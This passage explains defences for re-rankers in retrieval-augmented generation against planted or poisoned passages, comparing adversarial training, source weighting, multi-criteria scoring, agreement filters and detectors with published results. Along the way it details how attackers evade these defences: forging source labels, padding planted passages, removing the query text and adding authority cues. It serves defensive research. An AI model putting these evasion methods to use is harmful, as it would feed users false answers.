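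Testing with a single format can easily mislead. For the model Gemma on the FEVER dataset, BGE was 0.3 points behind BM25 in the usual format but 0.16 points ahead when averaged over all eight. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but a developer who ran only the usual format might have reported that re-ranking hurts performance. Averaging over formats takes more runs, but it prevents an arbitrary choice of labels from determining the result.

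### Training on attacked passages

A developer who finds a weakness through testing then has to decide where to fix it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* sorts RAG defences into four stages: retrieval, re-ranking, generation and *traceback*, which means searching for the document responsible for a wrong answer. At the re-ranking stage, the developer can change the model or adjust the scores it produces.

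*Adversarial training* changes the model by adding attacked passages to its training data. Tamber and colleagues tested it on an embedding model, on a pointwise re-ranker with 0.6 billion parameters and on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. They used the sentence injection and query injection from Tamber and Lin's tests, along with three kinds of edit to irrelevant passages:

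- *Simple edits* insert, delete or swap characters and words.
- *Gradient-guided swaps* replace tokens with ones that the model's gradients suggest will raise the score.
- *Model-suggested swaps* replace words with ones that a second language model finds plausible in context.

For simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and injected sentences, the training adds a penalty to the usual loss whenever the attacked version d′ scores higher than the clean version d:

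penalty = w · max(0, s(q,d′) − s(q,d))²

This is a *squared hinge* penalty, and w sets its strength. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.09 if an advert raises the home cook's passage from 2.0 to 2.3, and zero if it lowers the passage to 1.8. For query injection, the penalty compares the score of the irrelevant passage containing the query with that of a relevant passage. If the roof page with the query scores 3.5 and the home cook's passage scores 3.0, the penalty is 0.25.

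The researchers also tried two methods without a hinge. One, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts the vectors of the input words slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model on the shifted input as well. The other trains the model to give a passage and its paraphrase similar scores. The combined version uses every method except the paraphrase one.

The next table gives the re-ranker's results. For the first three attacks, the percentage is how often an irrelevant passage reached first place, and the number in brackets is the average number of edits, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. Sentence injection succeeds if the altered passage scores higher than the original, and query injection succeeds if the irrelevant passage ranks first. The last column gives the average nDCG@10 on ordinary ranking tests, multiplied by 100.

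| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Model-suggested swaps | Sentence injection | Query injection | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% | 3.08% | 61.5 |
| Simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% | 3.05% | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% | 2.96% | 61.5 |
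| PGD | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% | 3.29% | 62.2 |
| Injection | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.20% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% (114) | 98.3% (55) | 94.5% (88) | 21.1% | 2.57% | 62.3 |
| Combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

Injection training almost eliminated both injection failures, but the swap attacks then needed slightly fewer edits. Training on simple edits made all three kinds of edit harder, but sentence injection succeeded slightly more often. A developer who tested only the attack used in training would miss these side effects.

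Combined training kept nearly all the protection against injection and made the edit attacks take more work, but at least 80% of them still succeeded. These success rates assume a very persistent attacker, who can score up to 256 versions of a passage at each of 512 steps. When Tamber and colleagues used a smaller search, adversarial training seemed to lower success rates much more. A small simulated attack can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

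Ranking quality rose from 61.5 to 62.4, so the common objection that adversarial training lowers it doesn't apply here. PGD or paraphrases alone gave nearly the same gain. Training the combined re-ranker took about 40 hours on four Nvidia H100 processors, which is substantial but manageable for a model of this size.

Protection also varied by model type. Injection training reduced the embedding model's sentence-injection failures only to 10.2%, from 31.2%. That model converts the passage into a vector before comparing it with the query, so it may be less able to detect which sentence is unrelated. In the reward model, injection training helped against all three kinds of edit.

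The re-ranker's 0.20% is a narrow result because the training penalty stops once the altered passage scores no higher than the original. A copy of the home cook's passage with an advert could therefore rank just below the clean one and still be in the top five. This was the more common failure in Tamber and Lin's earlier tests. To prevent it, training would have to require a clear drop in score, and the developer would have to decide how much one bad sentence should lower the score.

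A penalty based on unrelated sentences also does not train the model to rank "four days" above "three weeks". Changing the training negatives to reduce source bias has the same limit.

### Weighting by the source

A system can use information about the publisher instead. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the query by a fixed weight for its type of source:

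score(q,d) = sim(q,d) × λ(source of d)

They set the weights by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for machine-written text. The similarities in this example are invented, but the weights are theirs:

| Page | Similarity | Source type | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food agency, four days | 0.70 | Government | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Recipe site, four days | 0.85 | Blog | 0.50 | 0.43 |
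| Home cook, four days | 0.75 | User-generated | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Planted page, three weeks | 0.85 | Machine-written | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| The same page with a forged label | 0.85 | Government | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The planted page ranks last with the correct label but first with the forged one, so the method is only as reliable as the system's evidence for the label. A verified web address, which Yao and colleagues used in their test, is better evidence than a description in the page's own text.

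Large differences between weights can also promote pages that don't answer the question. With these weights, no blog can outrank a government page whose similarity is above 0.56, even if the blog's similarity is a perfect 1. A government page on rice imports with a similarity of 0.60 would score 0.54 and outrank the recipe site's correct answer.

The only trial of this formula is small. The researchers built a collection of 120 health documents, ten of them false and planted, and ran ten queries. Planted documents filled 16 of the 50 top-five places (32%) without the weights and 14 (28%) with them. Their share fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The researchers did no significance test, and with these numbers the overall fall could easily be due to chance.

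The share of relevant documents in the top five rose much more, from 48% to 72%. The planted documents lost only two of their places, so most of this gain came from displacing other documents. All the planted documents had labels with low weights, which made the test easier than a real attack. In a further test with false labels, the planted documents were harder to suppress.

The trial multiplied an embedding model's similarity score by the source's weight, but a cross-encoder would need a different formula because its scores can be negative. Multiplying a negative score by a positive weight below 1 raises it, and smaller weights raise it more. A score of −4 becomes −3.6 with the government weight and −1.2 with the machine-written one, so the less trusted page would rank higher. A developer can avoid this by converting scores to probabilities before applying the weights.

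### Scoring several criteria at once

An LLM re-ranker can judge quality from the text without any source labels. LeVine and Varjavand (2025), in *Relevance Isn't All You Need*, prompted GPT-4o to give each passage 0 to 10 for relevance and 0 to 5 for each of five other properties: depth, diversity of perspectives, clarity, authoritativeness and recency. The final score is

score = relevance + 0.5 × (sum of the five other marks)

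On 107 technical questions about AI research papers, re-ranking by other criteria as well as relevance produced more relevant passages and better answers than no re-ranking. Re-rankers that considered only relevance also found relevant passages, but the answers got worse. A second version, in which the model first chose criteria to suit the query, did better still but took longer. GPT-4 graded the passages and the answers, so the results depend partly on how one model grades.

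The collection contained research papers, whose authors had no reason to write for this re-ranker. On the open web, the formula would reward some cues that authors can easily add. The five extra properties are worth up to 12.5 points together, more than relevance itself. Suppose mentioning experts raises the polished rice passage's authoritativeness mark from 2 to 4, and the date raises its recency mark from 1 to 5. The passage gains 0.5 × (2 + 4) = 3 points, as much as if its relevance mark rose from 6 to 9.

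If a system adds up scores for each criterion, high marks for relevance and style can make up for an untrustworthy source, much as relevance offset the stance scores in Chaves Lima and colleagues' tests. Multiplying by a source weight instead can push a correct answer down the ranking because its source has a low weight. A system could reduce both problems by taking authority and date from verified records and limiting how many points they can add. It would still need a paired test for each criterion, because telling models to ignore prestige changed their stated reasons more than their choices.

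### Agreement among documents

Another defence compares the retrieved documents with one another. If the food agency, the recipe site and the home cook all give four days and one page gives three weeks, that page is suspect. GRADA, a re-ranking method that Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, uses this kind of agreement by treating the documents as a graph.

ProGRank instead tests how fragile each document's match with the query is. In *ProGRank* (2026), Yin, Qi and Cheng assume that an attacker's optimised text often owes its high score to a few features, so that small disturbances affect it more than ordinary text. The method hides random words or switches off random parts of the embedding model, 20 times per passage in the final tests. Each time, it calculates the gradient g of the similarity score for a small part of the model. One of its two measures of stability is

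consistency = ‖average of g‖ / √(average of ‖g‖²)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. If two runs both give the gradient (1, 0), consistency is 1. If they give (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 0.71. ProGRank turns low consistency into a penalty, adds a second penalty for runs that stray far from the average, and subtracts a share of the total from the passage's score.

ProGRank's evaluation included GRADA and used three attacks, PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG and LIAR-RAG, all of which used gradients to optimise their text. The defences protected three embedding models (Contriever, DPR and BGE), and three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote the answers. None of the models was a cross-encoder or LLM re-ranker. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of answers that gave the attacker's false claim, according to an LLM judge, and the second is the percentage that were correct.

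| Dataset | No defence | GRADA | ProGRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 91.2 / 0.9 | 8.1 / 28.6 | 0.0 / 39.0 |
| Natural Questions | 75.6 / 16.5 | 5.5 / 56.7 | 0.0 / 38.2 |
| MS MARCO | 89.1 / 8.1 | 2.7 / 42.6 | 0.0 / 44.7 |

Both defences blocked most of the attacks. ProGRank blocked more, but the system answered many more Natural Questions queries correctly with GRADA. GRADA was also faster, taking 0.9 seconds per query compared with 4.7 for ProGRank. When the attackers adapted to ProGRank, their success rate rose only to between 1.6% and 3.4%.

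The zeros may be based on few questions. The researchers say they tested about 80 questions per dataset, but several of the standard deviations printed for ProGRank are exactly what ten yes-or-no results would give. Both defences could also make answers worse when there was no attack. On HotpotQA, a score for how well the answers matched the reference fell from 0.440 to 0.251 with GRADA and to 0.304 with ProGRank. Each defence raised the score on one of the other two datasets and lowered it on the other.

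We can infer little from either result about fluent false pages that a language model writes without using gradients. Such a page can match the query through its whole subject and vocabulary, so there is little reason to expect the instability that ProGRank tests for. ProGRank does not claim that every planted passage is unstable.

A more basic weakness is that an attacker can defeat a check for agreement by planting enough false pages, as with the majority vote in Zhang and colleagues' system. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested their own version of a published filter that keeps the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other. The attacker planted five passages per query, and the filter examined ten candidates. Depending on the collection, it missed between 79% and 100% of the planted passages and removed between 19% and 53% of the genuine ones.

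The study didn't test why the filter failed, but five passages that agree with each other could easily form the largest set among ten candidates. The PoisonedRAG tests of GRADA also used five planted passages per query, but with 50 genuine ones in the pool. The comparison is imperfect because the methods differ, but it suggests that the proportion of planted documents matters more than their number.

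Some filters treat close agreement between passages as a sign of coordination. TrustRAG, for example, removes clusters of very similar passages. In the study's test of TrustRAG's released code on ten candidates, five of them planted, it removed 99.6% of the planted passages and 12.2% of the genuine ones. But when it received only the top five results, all five were planted for 86 of 100 queries, and it left the language model with no passages for 84 queries. It also has no cluster to detect when an attacker plants a single page. Genuine pages that copy the same official source may also form a cluster.

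### Detectors and their thresholds

A detector gives each passage a suspicion score and removes those above a threshold. Researchers often summarise its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random planted passage gets a higher score than a random genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

AUROC measures how a detector's scores order the passages, not which passages it removes. Suppose three genuine passages score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and three planted ones score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. The AUROC is 1, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 removes nothing.

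Kumar and Sahaym found nearly the same failure in a detector they had trained. On medical questions, it caught every planted passage in the original test. They then padded the planted passages with shuffled words to match the length of genuine ones. The AUROC stayed high, at 0.953, but the detector now missed 98.6% of the planted passages at its normal threshold. With a threshold chosen to remove 5% of genuine passages, it would have missed 32.1%.

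The detector had learned to treat short passages as suspicious. In a further test, removing the length feature from its input cut the miss rate from 98.8% to 2.6%. A different type of model with the same features missed nothing after this padding, so padding doesn't always defeat a detector that uses them. However, the same padding raised TrustRAG's miss rate from 0% to 82.7%.

The shuffled words were a control, like the neutral sentence in the paired test. A detector based on perplexity missed 36.1% of the planted passages when the researchers padded them with ordinary prose, but none when they used shuffled words of the same length. The fluency of the prose, rather than the added length, had therefore hidden the passages.

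PoisonedRAG's planted passages can also make a detector look good in tests, because they include the target question and a filter can succeed just by looking for it. On Natural Questions, a filter of this kind caught every planted passage and removed only 2.5% of the genuine ones, but on financial documents it removed 29.8% of the genuine ones. It would also remove the polished rice passage, although that passage gives the correct answer.

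Deleting the question from PoisonedRAG's passages hardly hurt the attack, since the first search still found 93% of them. But a reimplementation of RAGuard, a published content filter, went from missing 19.1% of the planted passages to missing 76.3%, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. The lower AUROC means that the filter's scores separated planted passages from genuine ones much less reliably, so a new threshold couldn't repair it. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used planted passages that contained the question, and twelve didn't report how many genuine passages the defence removed at the threshold it used.

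That omission matters because planted pages are probably rare in most real searches. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is planted, and a detector catches 90% of planted passages but wrongly removes 5% of genuine ones. Among 100,000 candidates, it would remove 90 planted passages and 4,995 genuine ones, so fewer than 2% of the passages removed would be planted. In the study's tests, between 9% and 75% of the candidates were planted, which makes any detector look more useful.

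These experiments were small, with 40 test queries for each collection. They didn't include a re-ranker, and the researchers had rebuilt most of the defences themselves. The researchers don't recommend their own detector as a defence, because an attacker who could query it got 97.7% of the planted passages past it.

A system with a re-ranker doesn't always need a fixed threshold. It can use the suspicion score to move passages down the ranking, then pass only the top five to the language model. In the example with six scores, that would put all three planted passages at the bottom, although none reaches 0.5. But this keeps planted passages out of the top five only if the first search finds at least five genuine ones. With three genuine passages and three planted ones, two of the planted passages would still reach the language model.
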